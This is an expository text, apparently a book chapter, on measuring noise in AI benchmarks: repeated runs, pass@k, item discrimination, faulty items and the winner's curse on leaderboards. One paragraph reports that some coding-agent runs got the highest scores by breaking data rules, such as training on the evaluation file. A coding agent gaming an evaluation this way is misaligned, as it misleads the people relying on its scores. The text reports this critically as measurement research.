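The coin-flip formula predicts more noise than the runs showed. DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks in the R2E-Gym scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives 2.1 points for that pass rate, so the observed variance was about half the coin-flip figure, which matches the half share of item noise in Wang's beta distribution. For Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold, the observed variance was only about a quarter of the coin-flip figure. These shares are approximate because, with ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

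Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model always choose the most likely token, but rounding errors and differences in how the hardware groups its calculations can still change the choice. At temperature 0, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in several configurations. Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being measured. DeepSWE-preview's average in the nano-agent scaffold was 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

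Bjarnason and colleagues traced one task that a model solved in one run and failed in another, both at temperature 0. The model had to add a method to a class in Django, a widely used web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording, which led to different first searches. The run that first searched a single file put the new code in the wrong place, while the run that first searched a whole directory solved the task.

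To find out how many runs a comparison needs, we can use the approximation

runs per agent ≈ 16 × SD² / gap²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires about 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

These counts cover only prediction noise, so they apply to comparing agents on these 500 tasks. After 9 runs each, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 0.7 points from prediction noise, so a 2-point gap is clearly significant. If the data noise of the difference were half the single-run prediction noise, as on MATH500, the total standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the same gap would not be significant for a new sample of tasks. The section on leaderboards covers the further problems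 with ranking many agents at once.

### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs allow two other scores besides the average. Pass@k is the share of items that a model passes in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share that it passes in all k. For an item with a chance p of success, the expected values are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate both scores from the observed runs. If a model passed an item in c of m runs, pass@k is the share of all sets of k runs that include at least one pass, and pass^k is the share that contain only passes. Item B in the earlier example had 6 passes in 8 runs. The 8 runs form 28 pairs. One pair contains both failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Fifteen pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

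On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. The model must therefore have failed many tasks on nearly every attempt and solved many others nearly every time.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the share of items that a model solved in some of its k runs but not all, so it is a simple measure of how many items are visibly stochastic for that model. For DeepSWE-preview, the gap was 37% of tasks over five runs. For Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold, which solved 63.5% of tasks on average, it was 27%. In Zhou and colleagues' programming study, it was about 20%. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reported mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases, using a mid-range model chosen to expose the variation.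 These differences reflect the models and settings as well as the benchmarks, and an item that is stochastic for one model may be easy for a stronger one.

Pass@k scores the best of k attempts, so it rises with k even though the model gets no better. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks in business software, with partial credit for each completed step. Taking the best of three attempts raised the scores by about 8 points. Comparing such a score with the scores of people who had one attempt would favor the model.

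Whether pass@k is the right score depends on how people will use the model. Wang imagines one model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly and another that always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong. The second model has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first model will solve everything with enough attempts, while the second will stay at 50%. Extra attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one succeeded. For that person, pass^k is the better score because it measures how often the model succeeds on all k attempts.

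### Hundreds of runs on one task

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 584 times on a single task. Each agent tried to improve a working program that trains a model to predict flight delays. The score was the chance that the resulting model would rank a delayed flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. The original program scored 0.715.

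In the main experiment, three agents each ran 52 times with each of two language models under fixed settings. The averages for the six combinations spanned 0.0095, less than the median standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Distinguishing the two agents that differed most on a given model would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

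Larger differences were easier to detect. A bigger language model from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors across about 150 runs of each model. Even so, if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Repeating the task was still worthwhile for someone who only needed a good program. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on separate data, raised the median score by 0.0081, close to the 0.0091 that the normal formula gives. In a ranking, such a gain would be misleading because it would disappear on the next run. Here the program from the lucky run remains better, although the agent is no more able.

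The highest scores came from breaking the task's rules on data. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment did this, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, including the seven runs with the highest scores. Excluding the ten runs lowered the top score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly affected the spread of the averages. Anyone who picks the highest score therefore has to check how the agent achieved it.

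All of these figures come from one task, so they measure item noise very precisely but are little evidence of which agent is better in general. Even switching to flights from the following year cut the programs' improvement over the original by two thirds.

### Separating special strengths from lucky answers

With results for many models, we can split the variance further than Wang does for one model. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, divides the variance of pass/fail results into four parts. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 30% chance of passing a hard one, while another has chances of 50% and 30%. The average of these four chances is 50%.

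| Part | What varies in the example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The models average 60% and 40% | 0.01 |
| Item | The items' pass rates are 70% and 30% | 0.04 |
| Model-by-item | Each chance is 10 points above or below what these averages predict | 0.01 |
| Residual | Average item noise, p(1 − p) | 0.19 |

The parts add up to 0.25, the total variance of a result with a 50% chance of success. From the averages alone, we would expect the better model to have an 80% chance on the easy item. Its actual chance is 90%, and the extra 10 points reflect a particular strength on that item, perhaps because the model saw something similar in training.

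Stanford AIMS Lab shows how to estimate the model and item parts from a table with one result per cell, but the model-by-item part and the residual remain combined. Suppose every model has a 50% chance of passing each item. The models have no special strengths, so the model-by-item part is 0 and the residual is 0.25. Now suppose each model always passes a random half of the items and always fails the rest, with a different half for each model. The model-by-item part is now 0.25 and the residual is 0. A single run produces the same kind of table in both cases, with passes and failures scattered at random. A second run would distinguish them, because about half of the results would change in the first case and none would change in the second.

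This matters for deciding what to do next. For n items and K runs of each, the reliability of a ranking is

M / (M + I/n + R/(nK))

where M, I and R are the variances of the model, model-by-item and residual parts. The item part drops out because all models face the same items. The table below compares two imaginary benchmarks, both with M = 0.01 and with I and R adding up to 0.20.

| Design | I = 0.01, R = 0.19 | I = 0.10, R = 0.10 |
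|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 items, 4 runs | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 100 items, unlimited runs | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 400 items, 1 run | 0.95 | 0.95 |

MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified look equally reliable after one run. On one of them, running the models four times is as good as using four times as many items, but on the other it is clearly worse. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, uses three runs for this reason and notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

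Wang's paired data noise corresponds to the model-by-item part, because the difficulty that two models share cancels out. On MATH500, its standard error was typically less than half that of the prediction noise, so its variance was less than a quarter as large. MATH500 therefore resembles the benchmark on which more runs help most. The residual was also large in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, where repeated trials of the same scenario varied more than different scenarios did on all nine measures.

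Agent leaderboards rarely contain exact repeats, in which the same model attempts the same task with the same scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzed nearly 30,000 attempts from one group of leaderboards. It could estimate models' particular strengths on individual tasks because many models attempted the same task with more than one scaffold. But it had too few exact repeats to separate chance from strengths specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task.

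### What more runs cannot fix

The table shows that averaging over even unlimited runs leaves the model-by-item part, which only more items reduce. With only 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking, even though they ran every model five times. Wang notes that leading benchmarks for agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and sometimes fewer than 100. A very hard task can be an exception, since solving an important open problem once is convincing evidence of ability. But most attempts at such a task fail, and a failed attempt provides almost no information.

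Adding more items of the same kind also improves reliability only up to a point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzed leaderboards in which each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and some models worked better with particular ones. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Testing the models with more scaffolds would address the problem directly.

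Repeated runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with 60% and 61% chances of correctly answering each of 100 true-or-false questions. In a single run, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. With enough runs the difference becomes certain, but both models would score 100% if they were graded on their most frequent answer to each question. Jarmak therefore recommends deciding before the experiment what size of improvement would matter in practice.

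Systematic errors are more serious, because they are the same in every run. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability. Averaging more runs would make the pass rate on the tests more precise, but no closer to the share of solutions that maintainers would accept.

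Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. A model that has memorized a solution may pass that task every time, which lowers the measured item noise and makes the score look more trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken too. More runs would not expose these tasks, because models can fail a broken task every time, just as they can a hard one.

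## Finding the questions that add noise: public benchmarks and their response records

Repeated runs are expensive and few benchmark teams publish them, but records of which model passed which item in a single run are much more common. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. With enough models, researchers can use such records to check whether strong models pass an item more often than weak ones, though not to measure the item's noise. If strong models don't pass it more often, the item may be adding noise to the ranking.

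### Item discrimination

An item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the result on that item and the score on the rest of the benchmark. For a pass/fail item, it equals

discrimination = (average score of models that pass − average score of models that fail) × √(p(1 − p)) / SD

where p is the share of models that pass the item and SD is the standard deviation of the models' scores. All scores leave out the item itself.

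Suppose six models each attempt a 100-item benchmark once. The table shows their results on four items (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and their scores on the other 96.

| Model | Good item | Hard item | Coin-flip item | Item with wrong key | Score on the other 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
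| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 17% | 50% | 33% | |
| Discrimination | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.62 | |

The models that pass the good item average 80 on the rest of the benchmark, and those that fail it average 50. On the coin-flip item, the averages are almost equal. On the item with the wrong key, the strong models answer correctly and are marked wrong, while two weak models happen to give the incorrect answer listed in the key.

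The hard item separates the best model from all the others, yet its discrimination is only 0.65. The highest possible correlation falls as the pass rate moves away from 50%, so a fixed cutoff is biased against very hard and very easy items.

Six models are also far too few for firm conclusions. If two of the six passed an item at random, its discrimination would be −0.62 or lower for 2 of the 15 possible pairs. For an item unrelated to ability, the standard error of the discrimination estimate is about 1/√(m − 1) with m models, which is 0.45 for six models and 0.11 for 80.

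### Item response curves

An item response curve shows how the chance of passing an item changes with ability. A common version is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%, and the discrimination parameter a sets how steeply the curve rises there. With b = 1 and a = 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, they pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time. For the items in the table above, the hard item's curve would lie to the right of the good item's, the coin-flip item's would be flat, and the curve for the item with the wrong key would slope downward.

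Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a version with two more parameters, a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for items that even the strongest models sometimes fail, perhaps because the question is unclear. They fitted it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks but had only 12 models, which is very little data for estimating four parameters per item.

A curve can also be drawn without a formula. To draw one for an item in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* sorts 66 models into six equal groups by their scores on the other items and plots each group's pass rate. On an item with a discrimination of 0.84, the pass rate climbs from the weakest group to the strongest. On two items with discrimination near or below zero, some of the stronger groups do worse than weaker ones.

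With one run per model, a 50% pass rate halfway up such a curve may reflect luck or lasting differences between the models. If each model there has an even chance of passing, item noise peaks where the curve is steepest. So a noisy item can be the most useful for comparing models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Statisticians measure this usefulness with Fisher information, the square of the curve's slope divided by the item noise. For the two-parameter curve, it equals a²P(1 − P). A coin-flip item is just as noisy, but its curve is flat, so its information is zero.

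The difference matters when researchers choose items. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues kept the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination parameters, the strong models all scored practically the same, because those items only separated strong models from weak ones. When they instead kept the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information, the ranking of strong models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. The rankings agreed on 20 of 21 pairs of models, up from 13 with the full set, so the improvement is large but rests on only seven models.

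### Searching nine benchmarks for faulty items

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used response records to look for faulty items in nine benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school math), MedQA (medical board exams), ThaiExam (Thai school and investment exams) and AIR-Bench (AI safety). The records came from the public HELM leaderboard and covered 40 to 91 models per benchmark.

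Their argument starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. This is fully justified only if all the items measure one ability and the average captures everything the results reveal about it. In that case, the chance of passing rises with ability on every item. Among models of equal ability, results on different items are independent, so any covariance between two items j and k must come from differences in ability:

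Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)) ≥ 0

X is the result on an item and p(θ) is the chance of passing it at ability θ. If we assume that the chance of passing each item rises with ability, the covariance between the results on two items can't be negative. An item that tends to correlate negatively with the others breaks this assumption and is worth checking.

Truong and colleagues tested three statistics that should all be positive for a sound item. The item–total correlation is the discrimination defined above, except that the total includes the item itself. The scalability coefficient is the sum of an item's covariances with all other items, divided by the amount chance would typically produce. The tetrachoric correlation treats each pass as a hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeding a threshold, and estimates how strongly two items' hidden quantities are related. Averaging an item's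 tetrachoric correlations with all the other items gives one number per item.

A tetrachoric correlation has the same sign as the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. Of the six models in the table, none passes both the good item and the item with the wrong key, one fails both, three pass only the good item, and two pass only the miskeyed one. The difference is 0 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −6, so the correlation is negative.

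GSM8K was a useful test of the three statistics because reviewers had already marked 88 of its 997 items as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. All three found these items faster than the earlier method, which looked for disagreement between models. However, each missed some faulty items, and they didn't all miss the same ones.

For the main review, Truong and colleagues ranked the items in each benchmark by average tetrachoric correlation and had people check the 50 most suspicious. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a psychologist specializing in math assessment reviewed the math, a native speaker reviewed ThaiExam, and one of AIR-Bench's creators reviewed that benchmark. The team checked the remaining questions against public sources such as Wikipedia.

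The reviewers found several kinds of fault. The answer key for one econometrics question described a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of the truth. Another question referred to a previous one that the models were not given. A GSM8K question had a correct key, but the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

The study's main result is a precision of up to 84%. In the benchmark with the highest precision, reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items. Precision was lower in the other eight benchmarks. It doesn't measure the share of all faulty items that the method found. GSM8K has 88 known faulty items, so even a perfect list of 50 could have included only 57% of them.

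Precision also has to be compared with the benchmark's overall share of faulty items. When people checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, they judged about 30 to be faulty, 28 of them because of the grading program. A random list of 50 questions would therefore have contained about 15 faulty ones. The study gives no such comparison for most of the other benchmarks.

Truong and colleagues used the same 100 questions to test an AI judge, OpenAI's o1. The judge received each question with its official answer and several models' responses, decided whether the question was valid, and gave a short reason for a person to check. They report a precision of 98%. With only about 30 faulty questions, a single false alarm would have lowered precision to about 97%, so the figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that the judge classified correctly. Either way, the result comes from one easy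 benchmark, and a judge would be less able to spot wrong official answers to questions it can't solve.

Faulty items can greatly change how strong models rank. According to the Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after reviewers revised the benchmark. Strong models answer nearly all the sound items on such a benchmark correctly, so the faulty ones account for much of the difference between their scores.

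The method depends on having many different models. Precision on GSM8K rose with the number of models and the number of organizations that made them. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so 80 of them provide less evidence than 80 independent test-takers would.

### Signal and noise in small-scale experiments

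*Signal and Noise*, an August 2025 study by the Allen Institute for AI, examines whole benchmarks and their subject areas instead of single items. It covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models, or 465 by the count in its main text. The study addresses the problem of choosing training data. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, see which dataset produces the best scores, and use it to train a large model. This works only if the datasets would rank in the same order with large models as with small ones. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order at both sizes.

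The study divides a benchmark's signal, the largest gap between any two models relative to their mean score, by its noise. To measure noise, it takes the scores of the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run and divides their standard deviation by their mean. This differs from prediction noise because each checkpoint is a slightly different model. It also takes less compute than training the same model several times, which it substitutes for. When the researchers trained 20 models with different starting values or data orders, the benchmarks that varied most between training runs were mostly the same ones that varied most between checkpoints.

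The main test used 25 datasets. It predicted the ranking of models with 1 billion parameters from the results of models with 60 million to 750 million. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, so it accounted for about 63% of the variation. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors, because a reliable ranking depends on how widely the scores are spread relative to how much each score fluctuates.

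The study then tested three ways of improving the ratio, the first of which was to keep only the subject areas with the highest ratios. On MMLU, 16 of the 57 subjects gave a better ratio than the whole benchmark and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, keeping six subject areas raised decision accuracy by 5 points. More items are therefore not always better. However, the cutoff for adding subjects was based on the same results used to measure the gain, so some of the gain may be luck.

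Low ratios may also point to faulty questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which earlier reviewers found errors in at least 5% of questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Two unrelated lists of 20 would share 7 subjects on average, and 10 or more about 8% of the time.

Averaging the scores of several checkpoints also helped a little, raising decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, the change was less than one percentage point.

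The largest gains came from replacing pass/fail scores with bits per byte, which measures the probability a model assigns to the text of the correct answer. This improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68% to 95%. Small models fail nearly all such problems, so their few passes are mostly luck, but they can still differ in the probability they assign to the correct answer. However, a model may assign a correct answer high probability without being able to produce it, so the new score measures something slightly different from pass/fail.

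### Near-tied answer options

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, May 2026) measured noise in individual items by comparing eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting values and the order of their training data. Each model had 410 million parameters and was analysed at ten checkpoints. The models answered multiple-choice questions by selecting the option with the highest probability per character, so the variation came from training, not from randomly sampling answers.

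In the HellaSwag benchmark, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the typical item had a standard deviation of 0.26 between seeds, compared with 0.07 in MMLU. Part of this difference arises because item noise peaks at a pass rate of 50%. The models passed the typical HellaSwag item 51% of the time and the typical MMLU item 16% of the time. A benchmark can therefore look stable because the models nearly always fail it.

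Haupt and colleagues divided each item's standard deviation by √(p(1 − p)) to remove this effect. After this adjustment, HellaSwag was still about three times as noisy as MMLU. The difference in pass rates alone would have made it only about 1.4 times as noisy.

Near-ties probably explain much of the rest. On HellaSwag items that the models got right, the correct ending was typically only about 0.3% more probable per character than the best wrong one. On MMLU, the advantage was about 50%. When two options are almost tied, a tiny difference in training can change which one the model picks. Near-ties are likely on HellaSwag because its wrong endings were chosen for being plausible to models.

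Within MMLU, items with smaller margins were noisier, with a correlation of −0.57. Within HellaSwag, the correlation was only −0.08, perhaps because nearly all its items are close to a tie. These models are thousands of times smaller than leading ones. An item that is a near-tie for a small model may be easy for a large one, and Haupt and colleagues say they can't tell whether the pattern would be weaker or stronger at a larger scale.

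### Whether to delete noisy items

Suspect items can distort rankings, which is the reason to remove them or give them less weight. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated item discrimination on five benchmarks from the results of 213 models. They divided each benchmark's items into five groups by discrimination. The ranking from the highest group had an average correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, while the lowest group could rank models in reverse. The high correlation is partly a result of the method, because an item gets a high discrimination value by agreeing with the others. When they weighted items by discrimination, two of the top ten models on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, moved five places.

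Haupt and colleagues make an economic argument for lower weights. If developers dislike risk, they will invest less in improving results that depend heavily on luck. In the simplest version of their model, the best weight for an item is

weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is the social value of better performance, x is how easily developers can improve it, s is the noise variance and r is the developers' aversion to risk. Like the shrinkage formula, it reduces the influence of a noisy result without discarding it.

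Deleting items that are pure coin flips does no harm, but the benefit can be small. Suppose 10 of 100 items are coin flips with an item noise of 0.25, and the other 90 average 0.12. Removing the ten lowers the standard deviation of a model's score between runs from 3.6 items to 3.3. Running the full benchmark twice and averaging the results would lower it to 2.6.

The greatest danger in deleting items with low discrimination is that they may measure a different ability. Suppose a benchmark has 80 algebra items and 20 geometry items, all equally good measures of their own subject. Skill varies equally in both subjects, the two skills are unrelated, and luck accounts for 90% of the variance in any single result. An algebra item has a discrimination of 0.29 and a geometry item only 0.07, because the rest of the benchmark is mostly algebra. Deleting the geometry items would raise reliability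 from 0.88 to 0.90, but the benchmark would no longer measure geometry.

Real benchmarks mix abilities. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzed which items models tend to pass or fail together in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It found four main groups, which seemed to reflect school subjects less than kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation and judging particular cases. Truong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that selecting items by their correlations can narrow what a benchmark measures.

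High correlations don't guarantee a good item either. The same OpenEval analysis examined about 1,000 simple deduction puzzles from the bAbI benchmark, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The items fell into three groups that almost perfectly matched the correct answer: wolf, sheep, and mouse or cat. Models' results therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, and items in the same group would correlate well even if no model could do the deduction.

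A ThaiExam question shows how hard it can be to decide whether an item is faulty. A doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem begins, and everyone is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The reviewer considered a different answer morally better and classified the item as faulty. It probably is faulty as a test of logical reasoning, but it might be a good test of familiarity with Thai social norms.

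Chance also produces false alarms. With 80 independent models, a sound item with a true discrimination of 0.15 would have a negative measured discrimination about 9% of the time. In a benchmark with 1,000 such items, about 90 would fall below zero.

Reruns and expert review together can usually identify the cause.

| Cause of low discrimination | Repeated runs of the same models | Expert review | Sensible response |
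|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in answering | Results change | Finds no fault | Average more runs or reduce the weight |
| Wrong key or grading error | Results mostly repeat | Finds the error | Correct it and regrade |
| Ambiguous question | Results may change or repeat | Finds several defensible answers | Rewrite the question or accept them all |
| Different ability | Results mostly repeat | Finds no fault | Keep the item, perhaps in a separate score |

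Reruns are practical if they cover only the flagged items. Running ten models eight times each on 50 items takes 4,000 attempts, and we can then estimate the item noise with the previous section's estimator. A model with an even chance of passing an item would get the same result in all eight runs only 1 time in 128. Reruns alone can't distinguish luck from ambiguity, because a model may interpret an ambiguous question differently each time. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, discussed later, were ambiguous for people too.

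Expert review is more convincing if the flagged items are mixed with randomly chosen ones and reviewers don't know which are which. Otherwise reviewers may look harder for faults in the flagged items, and nobody learns how common faults are in the rest. Anyone who deletes items should choose them using one set of models and check the effect on another, because regression to the mean applies to estimates of discrimination too.

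## The top of the leaderboard: SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena

The top-ranked model's score is probably too high, even if every item on the benchmark is sound, because top scorers have usually had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from oil lease auctions, where the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil in the ground.

### Close rivals and short benchmarks

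Suppose several models all have a true score of 79% on a 500-item benchmark. Each observed score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the models' luck is independent, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.0 point with two models, 2.1 points with five and 2.8 points with ten. Luck that the models share because they answer the same items doesn't affect who wins, so a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the average excess for ten models to 2.0 points.

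This effect is noticeable only when the models are close in skill. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 items. On average, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high, and the weaker model won 43% of the time. With true scores of 50% and 60%, the expected overstatement was less than 0.01 points, because the stronger model won almost every time regardless of luck.

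Each model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a benchmark four times as long halves the overstatement if the models are equally good. If they differ slightly, the overstatement falls even faster, because fewer of them have a realistic chance of ranking first on a longer benchmark.

The top-scoring model can be a good choice even if its score is overstated. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this overstatement from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. In the simulation with true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the winner's observed score averaged 51.5% and its true score averaged 50.3%. Someone who always picked the winner and trusted its observed score would overestimate its true score by 1.2 points on average, but would lose only 0.2 points on average compared with always picking the better model.

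### Reranking the models on smaller samples of tasks

To measure the overstatement directly, we would need many new sets of tasks from the same source. Xu and colleagues imitate them by resampling the existing tasks. They applied their method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood in February 2026, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, each a language model combined with a scaffold. The method has four steps:

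1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each of them.
2. Score all 173 models on the drawn tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73.

In the third step, the score on all 500 tasks stands in for the true score, which nobody knows. The multiplication is necessary because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. The average difference on SWE-bench Verified was about 1.5 points, which becomes 1.1 points after rescaling. The same calculation works for second place, third place and so on:

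adjustment for rank k = √(m/N) × average of (resample score − full score)

Here m is the number of tasks drawn, N is the number in the benchmark, and the average covers whichever model ranks k-th in each resample. Drawing whole tasks preserves the models' tendency to fail the same hard ones, so the estimate accounts for shared luck.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but this fails when models are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two models have the same true score, one leads by 2 points through luck, and the standard error of the difference is also 2 points. On a new set of tasks, each model would win half the time. The bootstrap treats the lucky lead as real, so the leader wins 84% of the resamples. The leader therefore changes too rarely across resamples, and the estimated winner's curse is too small. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise without changing the 2-point lead, so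 the leader wins 77% of resamples with 268 tasks and 56% with 12.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method removes the main part of the overstatement as the benchmark grows, provided that m also grows but becomes a negligible fraction of N. A draw of 268 out of 500 tasks is far from negligible, but very small draws hide real differences. In the simulation with true scores of 50% and 60%, the right adjustment was almost zero. Resamples of 268 tasks gave an adjustment of 0.18 points, and resamples of 41 tasks gave 0.82.

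The choice of m also matters for SWE-bench Verified, where the adjustment for first place rises from 1.1 points when m is 268 tasks to 1.9 points when it is 12. Xu and colleagues chose their rule (N to the power of 0.9) before they saw the results. On every leaderboard, it gave the smallest first-place adjustment of the six rules they tried, so they may have underestimated the inflation where the leaders are nearly tied. Berman and colleagues note that no established theory identifies the best value of m, and their simulations were sensitive to it.

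Each model attempted each task only once, so its results mix data noise with prediction noise. Both make results vary from task to task, so resampling tasks captures both, as long as luck is independent across tasks. Resampling misses anything that affected a whole run, such as a faulty server. Xu and colleagues describe their figures more narrowly, as uncertainty about the choice of tasks given the recorded answers, and say that the effect of generating new answers must be assessed separately.

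### Thirteen models in the top tier

Two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Both used Claude 4.5 Opus, but with different scaffolds. The downward adjustment was 1.12 points for first place and about 0.68 for second. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues subtracted the average, 0.90 points, from each score, leaving both at 78.3%.

The resamples also show how stable each rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, counting a shared first place as a fraction, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues' 80% rank interval leaves out roughly the best 10% and the worst 10% of a model's ranks. This interval was 1 to 6 for both leaders and 5 to 21 for the two entries tied for ninth place.

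Xu and colleagues then group the models into tiers. Starting from the top, they add models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. The first tier on SWE-bench Verified contained 13 models, whose intervals all included rank 6. The benchmark can't determine the order of these 13 at the chosen confidence level, though they may still differ in skill. The top tier would have 15 models with 90% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

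The top tier also depends on treating the 500 tasks as independent, although they come from just 12 software projects. In a stress test, Xu and colleagues made all the tasks from a project vary together. The adjustment for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank to four models. With only 12 projects, neither tier size is very reliable.

The estimated inflation is about as large as the typical gain from one record to the next. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, with a median gain of 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough, because the estimate applies to the leaders in February 2026 and the earlier records were probably inflated too. A half-point gain can be real, but it is only two or three tasks out of 500, so it is weak evidence of progress. Comparing the new leader with the previous one task by task would be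 more informative.

Adding tasks to SWE-bench Verified would reduce the expected overstatement for first place, but it would take many more tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate from the square-root rule that the benchmark would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the overstatement to 0.5 points, and about 10,000 to reduce it to 0.25.

### Fourteen leaderboards and a split-half check

Xu and colleagues applied the same method to 14 leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified. The adjustment for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven leaderboards. On 12 of the 14, the top tier contained more than one model. The table shows six examples.

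| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | Adjustment | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (requests from users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
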